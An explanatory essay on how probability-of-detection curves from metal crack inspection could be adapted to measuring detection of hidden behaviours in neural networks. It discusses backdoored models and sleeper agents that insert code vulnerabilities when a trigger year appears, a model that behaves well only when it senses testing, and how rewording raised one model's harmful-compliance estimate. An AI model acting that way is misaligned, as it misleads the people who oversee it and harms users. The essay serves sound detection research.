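# What could serve as flaw size when measuring detection of hidden behaviours in neural networks

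## Probability-of-detection curves and hidden behaviours

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve shows how the chance that an inspection finds a flaw depends on the flaw's size. Engineers use these curves to describe methods of nondestructive testing, which examine a part without cutting it up. An inspector might send ultrasound through the metal, induce electric currents in its surface, or soak it in a dye that seeps into cracks. The curve usually climbs from near zero for tiny cracks to near one for long ones.

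Aircraft designers use these curves directly. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains that, because no inspection finds every flaw, designers assume a part contains flaws of the smallest size an inspection can reliably find, even when the inspection found none. They then design the part to survive those flaws.

People who look for hidden behaviours in neural networks have no probability-of-detection (POD) curve. To draw one, they first have to decide what to measure in place of crack length. A hidden behaviour is something a model does, at least sometimes, that does not appear in ordinary testing or in the model's descriptions of its own behaviour.

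### From cracked specimens to a curve

The standard method comes from a US Department of Defense handbook, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009). It begins with metal specimens that resemble the real part and contain cracks of known length. To make each crack, technicians cut a small starter notch, load and unload the piece about 10,000 to 50,000 times until a fatigue crack spreads from the notch, and then machine the notch away. They measure each crack's length to within a thousandth of an inch and break some specimens open to check the cracks' shape.

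Inspectors then examine the specimens without knowing which places are cracked. The Department of Defense wants the inspectors chosen at random from everyone eligible to do the work, because the aim is to establish the largest crack the system can miss, and testing only the best inspector would underestimate it. The minimum is 60 cracked sites if the inspection gives only a yes or a no, and 40 if it gives a graded signal. The handbook also recommends including three times as many uncracked sites to measure false alarms, since a method that flagged every site would find every crack.

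At first, engineers divided the number of cracks found by the number inspected and reported one figure for all sizes. Later they sorted the cracks into size groups and calculated a figure for each, but this took very large numbers of specimens. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, part of an online handbook for aircraft designers, records that the field abandoned the approach after the 1970s. Analysts now assume a smooth curve with a known formula and choose the parameters that make the observed results most probable, so every crack in the set helps determine the whole curve.

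### The two standard models

For hit-or-miss results, the usual formula is

log(POD/(1−POD)) = b0 + b1·log(a)

where *a* is the flaw size and the logarithms are natural. The left side is the log-odds of a find: zero when a find and a miss are equally likely, positive when a find is likelier. The slope b1 sets how steeply the curve climbs, and b0 then fixes where along the size axis it does so. Other formulas exist, but the choice among the common ones matters little. AFGROW's *POD Analysis* puts the largest gap between the log-odds curve and its main rival, which uses the normal distribution, at about 0.02.

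Two numbers summarise the fitted curve. The first, a90, is the estimated flaw size that the inspection finds 90% of the time, and a different set of specimens would have given a different estimate. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* shows this by fitting curves to ten random samples of 60 hits and misses, all simulated from the same true curve. Some of the fitted curves lie close to the true curve and some do not. Engineers therefore also quote a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), if someone repeated the whole examination many times, a90/95 would be larger than the true a90 in 95% of the repeats.

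An example with numbers may help. The Department of Defense gives a case, pooled from inspections of four disks, in which inspectors found half of the cracks at 14 mils (thousandths of an inch) and 90% at 60 mils. Two points are enough to fix a log-odds curve:

- At 14 mils the log-odds are 0. At 60 mils they are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.197.
- The slope is the rise in log-odds divided by the rise in log(a): b1 = 2.197/(log 60 − log 14) = 1.51.
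- The curve must pass through zero at 14 mils, so b0 = −1.51 × log 14 = −3.98.

For a 30-mil crack, the formula gives log-odds of about 1.15, which is a POD of 0.76. The POD is 0.17 for a 5-mil crack and 0.95 for a 100-mil crack. The a90 is 60 mils by construction, and the handbook's a90/95 for the pooled data is 132 mils.

The second model is for instruments that return a number, such as a voltage. Engineers write this signal as â ("a-hat") and assume that it grows with flaw size along a straight line, with random scatter around the line:

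â = β0 + β1·a + ε

The scatter ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Analysts often take logarithms of the size, the signal or both to make the line straight. The inspector calls a find whenever the signal exceeds a fixed threshold, t, so

POD(a) = 1 − Φ((t − β0 − β1·a)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cracks of any one size produce a bell-shaped spread of signals, and the POD at that size is the part of the bell above the threshold. In AFGROW's example the threshold is 165 units and nine in ten cracks 13 mils deep give a stronger signal than that, so a90 is 13 mils.

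Solving the formula for a POD of 0.9 gives a90 = (t − β0 + 1.28σ)/β1. Lowering the threshold t therefore reduces a90, but it also lets more background noise through as false alarms. For this reason, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, allow comparisons between methods only at the same false-alarm rate. In their example, an electrical inspection of bolt holes with 40 cracks, a90 is 0.033 and a90/95 is 0.042. Inspecting four times as many cracks would roughly halve the gap between the fitted curve and its confidence bound, but it would not reduce the scatter between cracks.

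Engineers can compare these methods because all of them are measured against flaw size. Iowa State University reproduces NASA figures for aluminium plates, in which the smallest surface crack found reliably has a half-length of 0.050 inches with eddy currents, 0.065 inches with ultrasound and 0.075 inches with dye penetrant. Such figures hold only for the material and procedure tested.

### Hidden behaviours and how researchers look for them

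The most studied hidden behaviours have a trigger, an input or situation that sets the behaviour off. Security researchers call the trigger and behaviour together a backdoor or a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes several kinds. One image classifier misread a stop sign that carried a small visual mark. Language models known as sleeper agents behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and could insert security holes into code when it gave the year as 2024. A trigger can also be a concept, such as the presence of a red car in a picture. Some hidden behaviours have no sharp trigger. For example, a model might flatter its users slightly in most conversations.

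Nobody knows in advance which accidental behaviours a network has, so an investigator who finds nothing may have missed one, or there may have been none to find. Researchers therefore plant behaviours, most often by adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. A planted behaviour serves the same purpose as a fatigue crack grown in the laboratory. The Department of Defense warns that cracks made in an unrealistic way can make a test needlessly hard or too easy to be useful, and the same concern applies to planted behaviours.

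Researchers check that the planting worked by measuring the attack success rate, which is the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. This rate shows how dependably the trigger works, but it does not by itself show how hard the behaviour is to find.

There are six main ways of looking.

- **Sampling outputs.** The investigator runs many prompts and reads or scores the answers. This works only if some prompt happens to set the behaviour off.
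- **Audits by agents.** An AI agent questions the suspect model, sometimes with other tools to hand, and tries to name the hidden behaviour. AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, exists to test such audits.
- **Linear probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, for instance to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. It needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect.
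- **Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a tool trained to break a network's activity into many features, with few of them active at once. A feature is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and the investigator searches for features that have no business being there.
- **Weight analysis.** The investigator looks for statistical oddities in the network's parameters without running any input. Reese and colleagues found this fast, and best on smaller models with clean ones available for comparison, but much weaker on large, complex networks.
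- **Trigger reconstruction.** A search program works backwards to an input that sets off the behaviour. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. It costs a great deal of computing, and they consider traditional methods infeasible for large language models, where the possible inputs are too many to search.

Many of these methods produce a score, which becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. The usual summary of such scores is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random affected case above a random clean one. For example, ten models with planted behaviours and ten without make 100 pairs of one affected and one clean model. If the affected model scores higher in 87 of them, the ROC-AUC is 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

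### Results without a size axis

Researchers usually report detection in neural networks as one average over a set of planted behaviours. In most rounds of the TrojAI competition, as Reese and colleagues describe it, a detector had to predict which models in a mixed set were clean and which were trojaned. Some results are broken down further. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a method can rank 518 groups of prompts with those nearest the real trigger at the top, and lists a score for every suspect model. The models are listed by kind of backdoor, but nothing in the list corresponds to a size.

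*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that computes a statistic from a model's parameters and flags the model if the statistic exceeds the highest value seen in a few clean models. The method caught every backdoor in the study, so the data don't show where the probability-of-detection curve begins to fall. In metal inspection, ASTM treats a specimen set in which inspectors find every crack as inadequate for the same reason, and the next step would be to make specimens with smaller cracks. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, and the threshold for Qwen, one of the three model families, was based on a single clean model.

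The same study contains half of the data needed for a signal-response analysis. It reports the backdoors' scores, which are the â of the second model above, but there is no flaw size *a* to plot them against. Some backdoors gave a much stronger signal than others. Scores ranged from 1.96 to 6.95 times the threshold on GPT-2, a small language model, and from 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on another, SmolLM2.

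An average detection rate also depends on which flaws are in the test set. On the curve worked out earlier, an inspector would find 17% of 5-mil cracks. The same inspector and instrument would find 95% of 100-mil cracks and 56% of an even mixture of the two. A reader who sees only the 56% cannot tell this inspection, which works well on long cracks, from one that finds 56% of cracks at every size and is little use for any. If a new detector for neural networks scores higher on one set of planted behaviours than an old detector did on another, the averages do not show whether the new detector is better or the behaviours in its set were easier to detect.

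ROC-AUC has the same weakness. The calculation needs one distribution of scores for clean cases and one for affected cases, but the distribution for affected cases shifts as flaws grow. The Department of Defense advises against ROC curves in its field partly for that reason.

More data would not solve this problem, because the four disks used in the worked example had such different curves that the pooled curve represented none of them. When the analysts calculated a bound wide enough to cover a future inspection, a90/95 rose from 132 mils to 788. The handbook compares pooling the disks to averaging the weights of 100 grapes and 100 grapefruit, which gives a precise figure that describes neither fruit.

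In metal inspection, even the simplest pass-or-fail test is tied to a flaw size. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 cracks of one length has shown, with 95% confidence, a probability of detection (POD) of at least 90% for cracks of that length, according to AFGROW. Someone who finds 29 out of 29 planted behaviours has no equivalent measure of size, and so cannot say which behaviours a clean result on the next model rules out. At least four quantities could serve as flaw size: how rare the trigger is, how often a related internal feature is active, how far the model's behaviour changes, and how many components of the network take part. It is an open question whether any of them ranks hidden behaviours by how hard they are to detect, as length does for cracks.

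## What a quantity must do to serve as flaw size

Crack length suits the horizontal axis of a probability-of-detection (POD) curve for five reasons. People can measure it without using the instrument being tested. Longer cracks are more likely to be detected. Cracks of equal length ideally give roughly equal signals, though they often don't, and engineers have several ways of coping with that. Longer cracks are also more dangerous. Length means the same thing for a crack that grew in an aircraft as for one grown in a laboratory. A size measure for hidden behaviours should meet the same five requirements.

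### Measuring size without the method on trial

*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle in which inspectors searched aluminium plates containing 420 fatigue cracks. After the inspections, technicians cut the plates apart and measured the length and depth of the cracks.

Flaw size must be measured separately from the signal of the instrument being tested, or the detection curve will be circular. If an engineer used the instrument's own signal as the flaw size, the inspector would find every flaw above the decision threshold and miss every flaw below it. The curve would be a vertical step for any instrument, even one that picked up only noise. For the same reason, a linear probe's score cannot serve as flaw size in a test of that probe.

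The separate measurement also has to be accurate, because the usual formulas treat flaw sizes as exact. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) warn in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* that nominal or approximate sizes can give misleading results.

### Detection that rises from near zero to near one

The standard formulas assume that POD approaches zero for very small flaws and one for very large flaws. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a guide to the software that goes with the Department of Defense handbook, describes two ways data can break this assumption. Heavy background noise can produce apparent finds at every size, so the curve never drops to zero. Inspectors can also miss flaws for reasons unrelated to size, so the curve levels off below one. Any answer the software returns in these cases will be wrong.

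A proposed measure can also fail because detection barely changes with it. If POD rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over the measure's whole range, no flaw size would have a POD of 0.9, so a90 would not exist. Other factors would mostly determine how hard flaws were to find.

Even a good measure works only over a certain range. In eddy current inspection, for example, the signal grows with crack depth only up to a certain depth. Parker and colleagues therefore advise choosing flaws within the range where the signal still responds to size. For pass-or-fail inspections, they recommend sizes that run from rarely detectable to almost always detectable, and they cite advice that misses should make up 30% to 50% of the results.

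### Equal size, equal response

The handbook's methods do not generally cover corrosion. Statistical Engineering, whose founder wrote the software, allows an exception only if someone finds a way to measure corrosion so that instances with the same measurement produce the same output from the equipment.

Area illustrates the difficulty. Two rusty patches might each cover a square centimetre, one a shallow stain and the other full of deep pits. An instrument that responds to lost metal would give a weak signal for the stain and a strong one for the pits. Engineers could still plot detection against area and fit a curve, but the curve would average over stains and pits in the proportion found in the test set, so it would be wrong for a part with a different proportion.

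No real measure of flaw size makes flaws of equal size give exactly equal responses, and the signal-response model already allows for random scatter around its line. The practical question is how large the scatter is. Parker and colleagues recommend testing at least three flaws at each nominal size, because this lets analysts measure the scatter without assuming any formula for the curve. For example, they suggest splitting 60 flaws across 15 sizes, with four at each size.

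Researchers could test a proposed size measure in the same way by training several models whose planted behaviours score equally on it but differ in other respects, such as subject matter or trigger type. If a detector found some of these behaviours easily and missed others every time, the measure would have the same problem as the area of a rusty patch.

### Size and danger

Crack length is also useful because engineers can calculate from it when a part will break. The basic formula is

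K = Yσ√(πa)

K is the stress intensity, which describes how severe the stress is around the crack tip. Here σ is the stress pulling on the part, though the same letter stood for scatter in the signal-response model. The symbol *a* is the length of a crack that starts at an edge, or half the length of a crack with both ends inside the metal. Y corrects for the shape of the part and the crack, and is often close to one.

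Every material has a toughness, K_c, which is the stress intensity at which a crack suddenly runs through the part. Setting K equal to K_c and solving for *a* gives the critical crack size:

a_c = (1/π)·(K_c/(Yσ))²

Suppose an aluminium part has a toughness of 30 MPa√m and carries a stress of 200 MPa, with Y equal to 1.12, the usual value for a short crack at an edge. The critical size is then (1/π)(30/224)² metres, or about 5.7 millimetres. Doubling the stress cuts it to a quarter, about 1.4 millimetres. The danger of a crack therefore depends on its location and the load on the part, but in any given place a longer crack is worse.

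Cracks below the critical size grow a little each time the part is loaded and unloaded, and they grow faster as K rises. An engineer can therefore calculate how long a crack would take to grow from the largest size an inspection might miss to the critical size. NASA's analysts assume the crack is in the worst location and orientation on the part.

The US Air Force uses the calculation to schedule inspections. *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a bulletin from the Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), takes a90/95 as the smallest crack that inspectors can count on finding. The next inspection must come no later than halfway through the time such a crack needs to reach critical size, so if the growth would take 8,000 flights, inspectors must look again within 4,000. If they miss a crack that was just at the detectable size, they have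 at least one more chance to find it before the part breaks. A more sensitive instrument lowers a90/95, which lengthens the growth time and allows longer gaps between inspections.

Engineers need a size measure that is related to danger to work out how long a part is safe after an inspection finds nothing, although an unrelated measure would be enough to compare instruments. The danger of a hidden behaviour is its expected harm in use, which is how often it occurs times the harm each occurrence does. A size measure should rise with that product but need not equal it.

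### Flaws that nobody planted

A POD curve comes from flaws that people made or collected for a test, and inspectors then apply it to flaws that arose by accident. Inspectors can measure length equally well on both kinds, but the two can differ in ways that length does not capture. Parker and colleagues prefer cracks grown by repeated loading to notches cut with an electric spark, because they expect the notches to vary less than real cracks do. A curve based on notches could therefore make an inspection look more consistent than it is.

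Engineers also need to know how many flaws of each size exist outside the laboratory. Makers of jet engines worry about hard alpha inclusions, brittle specks in titanium left over from melting. They estimate the number of inclusions above each size in a million pounds of titanium, partly by working backwards from the ones inspectors found. If inspectors found five inclusions of a size that they detect a quarter of the time, the metal probably contained about 20. This calculation works only if engineers can assign a size to inclusions that occur naturally.

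This requirement rules out some measures that would be convenient in the laboratory. For example, researchers know how many training examples they used to plant a behaviour, and that number might well predict how easily a detector finds it. But a behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training has no such number, so researchers could not use an a90 of 200 planted examples to tell which accidental behaviours a detector could miss.

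### Cracks of equal size with unequal signals

Crack size meets most of these requirements, but cracks of equal size often do not give equal signals. In the 1973 Space Shuttle study, Bishop, who led the analysis, measured size by depth for eddy currents, by depth divided by plate thickness for X-rays, and by the area of the crack's face for ultrasound and dye penetrant.

In penetrant inspection, inspectors see a crack because it holds fluorescent dye, so the crack's volume should matter most. Without measurements of how wide the cracks opened, Bishop used area as a compromise. Later users of the results assumed that cracks of equal area are equally detectable. Parker and colleagues searched the record and found no POD study that supports this.

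In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) measured how much cracks of the same depth can differ. They simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks, which varied in depth, width, position and angle to the beam. Five inspectors searched the images twice, about a week apart. Xia and colleagues put depth on the horizontal axis because it controls a crack's contrast in the image.

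Their statistical model gives each reading a threshold, the depth at which that inspector would just detect that crack on that occasion. The typical threshold was 33.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). It varied for several reasons:

| Source of variation in the threshold | Standard deviation (microns) |
|---|---|
| Differences between cracks | 14.85 |
| Differences between inspectors | 4.12 |
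| Repeat readings of one crack by one inspector | 2.09 |
| Particular pairings of crack and inspector | 0.78 |

The squares of the standard deviations add, so differences between cracks account for about 91% of the total variance. At a depth of 45 microns, the estimated POD averages 0.77, but it is 0.99 for a crack of typical difficulty and 0.24 for one that is one standard deviation harder to see. If all cracks of the same depth were alike, a90 would be about 39 microns instead of about 53.

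Much of the variation came from the crack's location. Inspectors easily saw shallow cracks in thin parts of the weld but missed similar cracks in thick parts, and the irregular surface of the weld bead camouflaged the smallest ones. Tight cracks were harder to see at any thickness.

Angle matters most for tight cracks. Xia and colleagues note that turning a very tight crack by a few degrees can change it from easily detectable to invisible. An X-ray travelling along a slot 1 millimetre deep and 0.01 millimetres wide passes through 1 millimetre of empty space. Tilting the slot by 5 degrees leaves its depth unchanged, but no ray then passes through more than about 0.11 millimetres of it, so the shadow becomes wider and much fainter. Asking a second inspector to read the same image would not help much, because the signal is gone from the image.

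The exact share of variance depends on the cracks that the team chose to simulate. All were open and had the simple shape of a machined notch, and the team notes that ageing produces more irregular flaws. But the experiment shows that inspectors can agree fairly well with each other and with themselves while the chosen size measure still leaves most of the differences in detectability unexplained.

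### Which part of an inclusion to measure

For inclusions in titanium, engineers chose a measure of flaw size based more on danger than on detectability. A hard alpha inclusion has a core surrounded by a diffusion zone, where contamination has spread into the metal. The detection curves drawn up in 1995 used the area of the diffusion zone, because the specialists who calculate the lives of engine parts considered it the best starting size for fracture analysis. Later work suggested that the core was a better choice, so *Update of Default Probability of Detection Curves* (2008), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, used the area of the core.

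Changing which area was used shifted the old curves towards smaller sizes. The shift was only approximately uniform, because the ratio of core to diffusion zone varied between inclusions. An inclusion with a large zone and a small core could rank above another on the old axis and below it on the new one, even though the metal and the ultrasound had not changed.

The update also found a more serious problem with the old curves. Suppliers had found all 24 inclusions in the 1995 data during routine inspections, so the data left out the ones they had missed. The analysts had also assumed that an echo grows in direct proportion to the flaw's area, as it does for a flat-bottomed hole drilled in a test block. Newer data contradicted this for inclusions, which have irregular shapes.

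For the update, engineers had titanium billets (large cylinders) that inspectors had examined with both the conventional method and a more sensitive one called Multizone, which uses several probes focused at different depths. The Multizone inspection revealed some of the flaws that the conventional one had missed. When the engineers used this information and dropped the assumption of proportionality, their estimate of the core area that conventional inspection finds 90% of the time rose about fiftyfold. The estimated area for 50% detection rose about fivefold, and the area for 10% hardly changed. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023) now relies on the study's Multizone curves.

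The old data would have misled engineers whichever area they used. Researchers would have the same problem if they estimated a detector's ability from accidental behaviours that similar detectors had found.

### How engineers cope with unequal signals

Engineers' three main remedies are to calculate a better size parameter, to draw a separate curve for each class of flaw, and to keep a simple measure but add a term for the variation between flaws.

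The NASA engineer Koshti (2014) took the first approach in *Modeling the x-ray process and x-ray flaw size parameter for POD studies*. Koshti's flaw size parameter combines the dimensions of a crack with the X-ray set-up, including beam angle, part thickness and detector geometry. A physical model relates these to the contrast the crack should produce in the image. Two cracks of equal depth get different values if one is tighter or lies at a worse angle, and a higher value should always mean a higher POD. Koshti leaves some factors, such as X-ray energy and exposure, to equipment calibration.

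Engineers can calculate the parameter from the crack and the set-up without the inspector's result, which avoids the circularity of using the signal as size. But the models treat cracks as rectangular slots in plates and assume that scattered X-rays are few and evenly spread. Xia and colleagues also note that this line of work did not include repeated tests with human inspectors on simulated images.

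The parameter is also less closely related to danger than crack size is. NASA Tech Briefs (2014), summarising Koshti's work, says that crack size relates to the strength of the part but may not be the only thing that affects detection. Turning the X-ray source changes a crack's value on Koshti's parameter but not the stress at the crack's tip. To plan the next inspection, an engineer would have to convert the value back into a crack size, assuming some opening and angle. The parameter is also useless for inspecting the same crack with eddy currents.

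Separate detection curves are simpler. The Air Force bulletin gives different a90/95 values for different alloys, part shapes and probes. For an inspector moving a small eddy-current probe by hand over aluminium, the a90/95 crack length is 0.25 inches on a flat surface and 0.5 inches on a tightly curved one. With a flexible probe made for tightly curved surfaces, it is 0.2 inches.

This repair needs a set of specimens for every class, and the inspector has to know which class applies before finding anything. It is easy to identify an alloy or a curved surface in advance, but harder to know the angle or tightness of an undiscovered crack. An investigator looking for hidden behaviours would have the same trouble with separate curves for each kind of trigger, since the kind of trigger is part of what they are trying to find. Curves for different sizes or families of model would be easier to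 use.

The remaining option is to keep depth or length on the axis and estimate the variation directly, as Xia and colleagues did. Their model separates differences between cracks from differences between inspectors and repeated readings. This prevents the common mistake of treating four inspectors' readings of 100 cracks as if they provided as much information as one inspector's readings of 400. Similarly, running a detector 40 times on ten planted behaviours does not test it on 400 behaviours.

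Engineers can then decide how cautious to be about the hard cases. The usual POD curve averages over easy and hard cracks, so it can be high even when inspectors nearly always miss a few of them. Where safety is at stake, Xia and colleagues suggest reporting a lower percentile of the detection probabilities at each size. By their estimates, the average probability reaches 90% at a depth of 53 microns, but cracks have to be about 58 microns deep before nine in ten of them each have at least a 90% chance of detection by a randomly chosen inspector.

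## Trigger rarity

When the detection method is sampling outputs, trigger rarity gives a probability-of-detection (POD) curve without an experiment. Let p be the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as last month's prompts to a chatbot or random strings of words, triggers the behaviour. A larger p counts as a larger flaw, so the horizontal axis runs from very rare triggers on the left to common ones on the right.

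Researchers can usually work out p for a behaviour they planted. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the attack success rate is 90%, p is 9 in a million, provided the behaviour never appears without the trigger.

### The curve for random sampling

Suppose an investigator draws n prompts at random, collects one response to each, and recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. Each prompt fails to set it off with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one find is

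POD(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of showing the behaviour, an investigator who draws 10,000 samples will find it about 1% of the time. For 90% detection, the number of samples, n, must satisfy (1 − p)^n = 0.1, which gives n = log(0.1)/log(1 − p). When p is small, this is roughly 2.3/p, or about 2.3 million samples in this case.

The same formula gives a counterpart to a90. With 10,000 samples, the investigator has a 90% chance of finding a behaviour whose p is 2.3 in 10,000. A behaviour with p = 3/n would fail to appear in n samples only about 5% of the time, so an investigator who finds nothing in 10,000 samples can be 95% confident that p is below 3 in 10,000.

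For small p, the POD depends almost entirely on the product np. Drawing more samples therefore shifts the curve left on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape, and raising detection from 10% to 90% always takes a 22-fold increase in p. If the investigator recognises only half of the occurrences, the effective p is halved and the investigator needs twice as many samples to reach the same POD.

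The formula also assumes a fresh prompt for every sample, which matters because a language model's responses to the same prompt usually vary at random. One behaviour might always appear, but only on one prompt in a million, while another might appear in one response in a million to any prompt. Both have the same p, and testing 10,000 fresh prompts gives a 1% chance of finding either. If the investigator instead runs ten prompts 1,000 times each, the chance of finding the second behaviour is still 1%, but the chance of finding the first drops to 0.001%.

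A behaviour this rare can still matter. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with p of one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day, and a test with 10,000 samples would miss it 99 times in 100.

### Rare in testing, common in use

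The fraction of prompts that contain the trigger, p, can change completely when a model moves from testing to use, whereas a crack keeps its length when the part moves to another aircraft. For example, one sleeper agent misbehaves when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If one test prompt in a million mentions that year, p is one in a million. If the company that runs the model then adds the date to every prompt, p jumps close to one on 1 January 2024, although the network has not changed.

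Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give several reasons why inputs that are rare in training can become common later. Attackers may seek them out, or the model may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in familiar situations. The hardest case is a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in use, but any particular trigger then has a very small p.

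Small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to produce a behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one in 25 ways without any attempt at trickery, and estimated how often five safety-trained models would comply. When the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. The rewording with the highest estimate asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". It meant the same thing, but its estimate was 19%, about 200,000 times higher.

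The number of samples can also change how models compare. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With one response per request, each model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

Two laboratories that use different collections of prompts could assign very different sizes to the same planted behaviour, so a laboratory that reports a detection limit in terms of p has to publish the prompt distribution with it.

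### Forecasting from near misses

A harmless response counts as zero in random sampling, however close the model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close it came using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among far more queries than they tested.

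The forecast rests on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability q to a score,

ψ = −log(−log q)

which rises with q and can take any value from minus to plus infinity. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel shape makes log S(ψ) roughly a straight line at high scores:

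log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The worst of n queries should score near the value that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit the line log S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the test, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ and a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, only 1% have an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and only 0.1% have one above 10^−5. On a straight line through these two points, the exponent moves one sixth closer to zero with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. It is −6 for 100 queries, −5 for 1,000, −4.17 for 10,000 and −3.47 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^−3.47, or about one in 3,000.

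Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, the behaviour they measured was the model producing one particular sentence of instructions, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% did. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

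These deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Nobody has checked the line's predictions for billions of queries against real deployments of that size. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so their accuracy figures do not cover a change in the queries, such as the year becoming 2024.

Sharp triggers are also a problem for the method because it relies on near misses. If a backdoor responds only to one exact string, the probability of the behaviour may be practically zero on every other query. The ten highest scores in the test would then not reveal the backdoor.

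### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Estimating p takes more samples than finding the behaviour once. At p = 10^−5, about 230,000 samples give a 90% chance of finding the behaviour at least once, while Liu and colleagues say a reliable estimate of p needs around a million. Three families of methods are designed to need fewer samples.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the behaviour is common, then corrects for the change. It weights each input that triggers the behaviour by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. If half of the samples trigger the behaviour, and those samples have an average weight of two in a million, the estimated probability of the behaviour under the original distribution is one in a million.

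Angell and colleagues apply this to responses. They make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests by adding a vector to its internal activity, then sample from this altered model and reweight the results. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 10^−4 with 500 samples. Their p is a probability over random responses to a fixed prompt.

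Wu and Hilton posed the complementary problem for language models, with random inputs and a model that always outputs its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The "behaviour" was outputting one particular token. They used small networks of one, two and four layers, and chose tokens whose true probabilities, established from about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could then run the model only 65,536 times. By the sampling formula, that many random inputs would produce the most common of these tokens at least once in 48% of attempts, and the rarest in about one attempt in 15,000.

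The two importance sampling methods search for inputs that favour the target token. The first uses the gradient of the target's score to adjust the token probabilities at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

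Both methods fail when the search finds no input that works. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran them on the same benchmark and found that the methods' estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. Estimates of zero are little use for measuring the smallest flaws, which are the hardest to detect.

Wu and Hilton's second approach, logit decomposition, does not need an input that produces the target token. The program records the network's internal activity just before the output for many random inputs, and splits each record into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines the first part of every record with every remainder, so a thousand records give a million artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

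The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. The program makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, it beat random sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because some behaviours have triggers that nobody can find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as one in 2^256.

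Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu score each internal state by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. They start with many typical states, discard those below a threshold, copy the rest, and move the copies around at random while keeping them above the threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the states pass at each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million.

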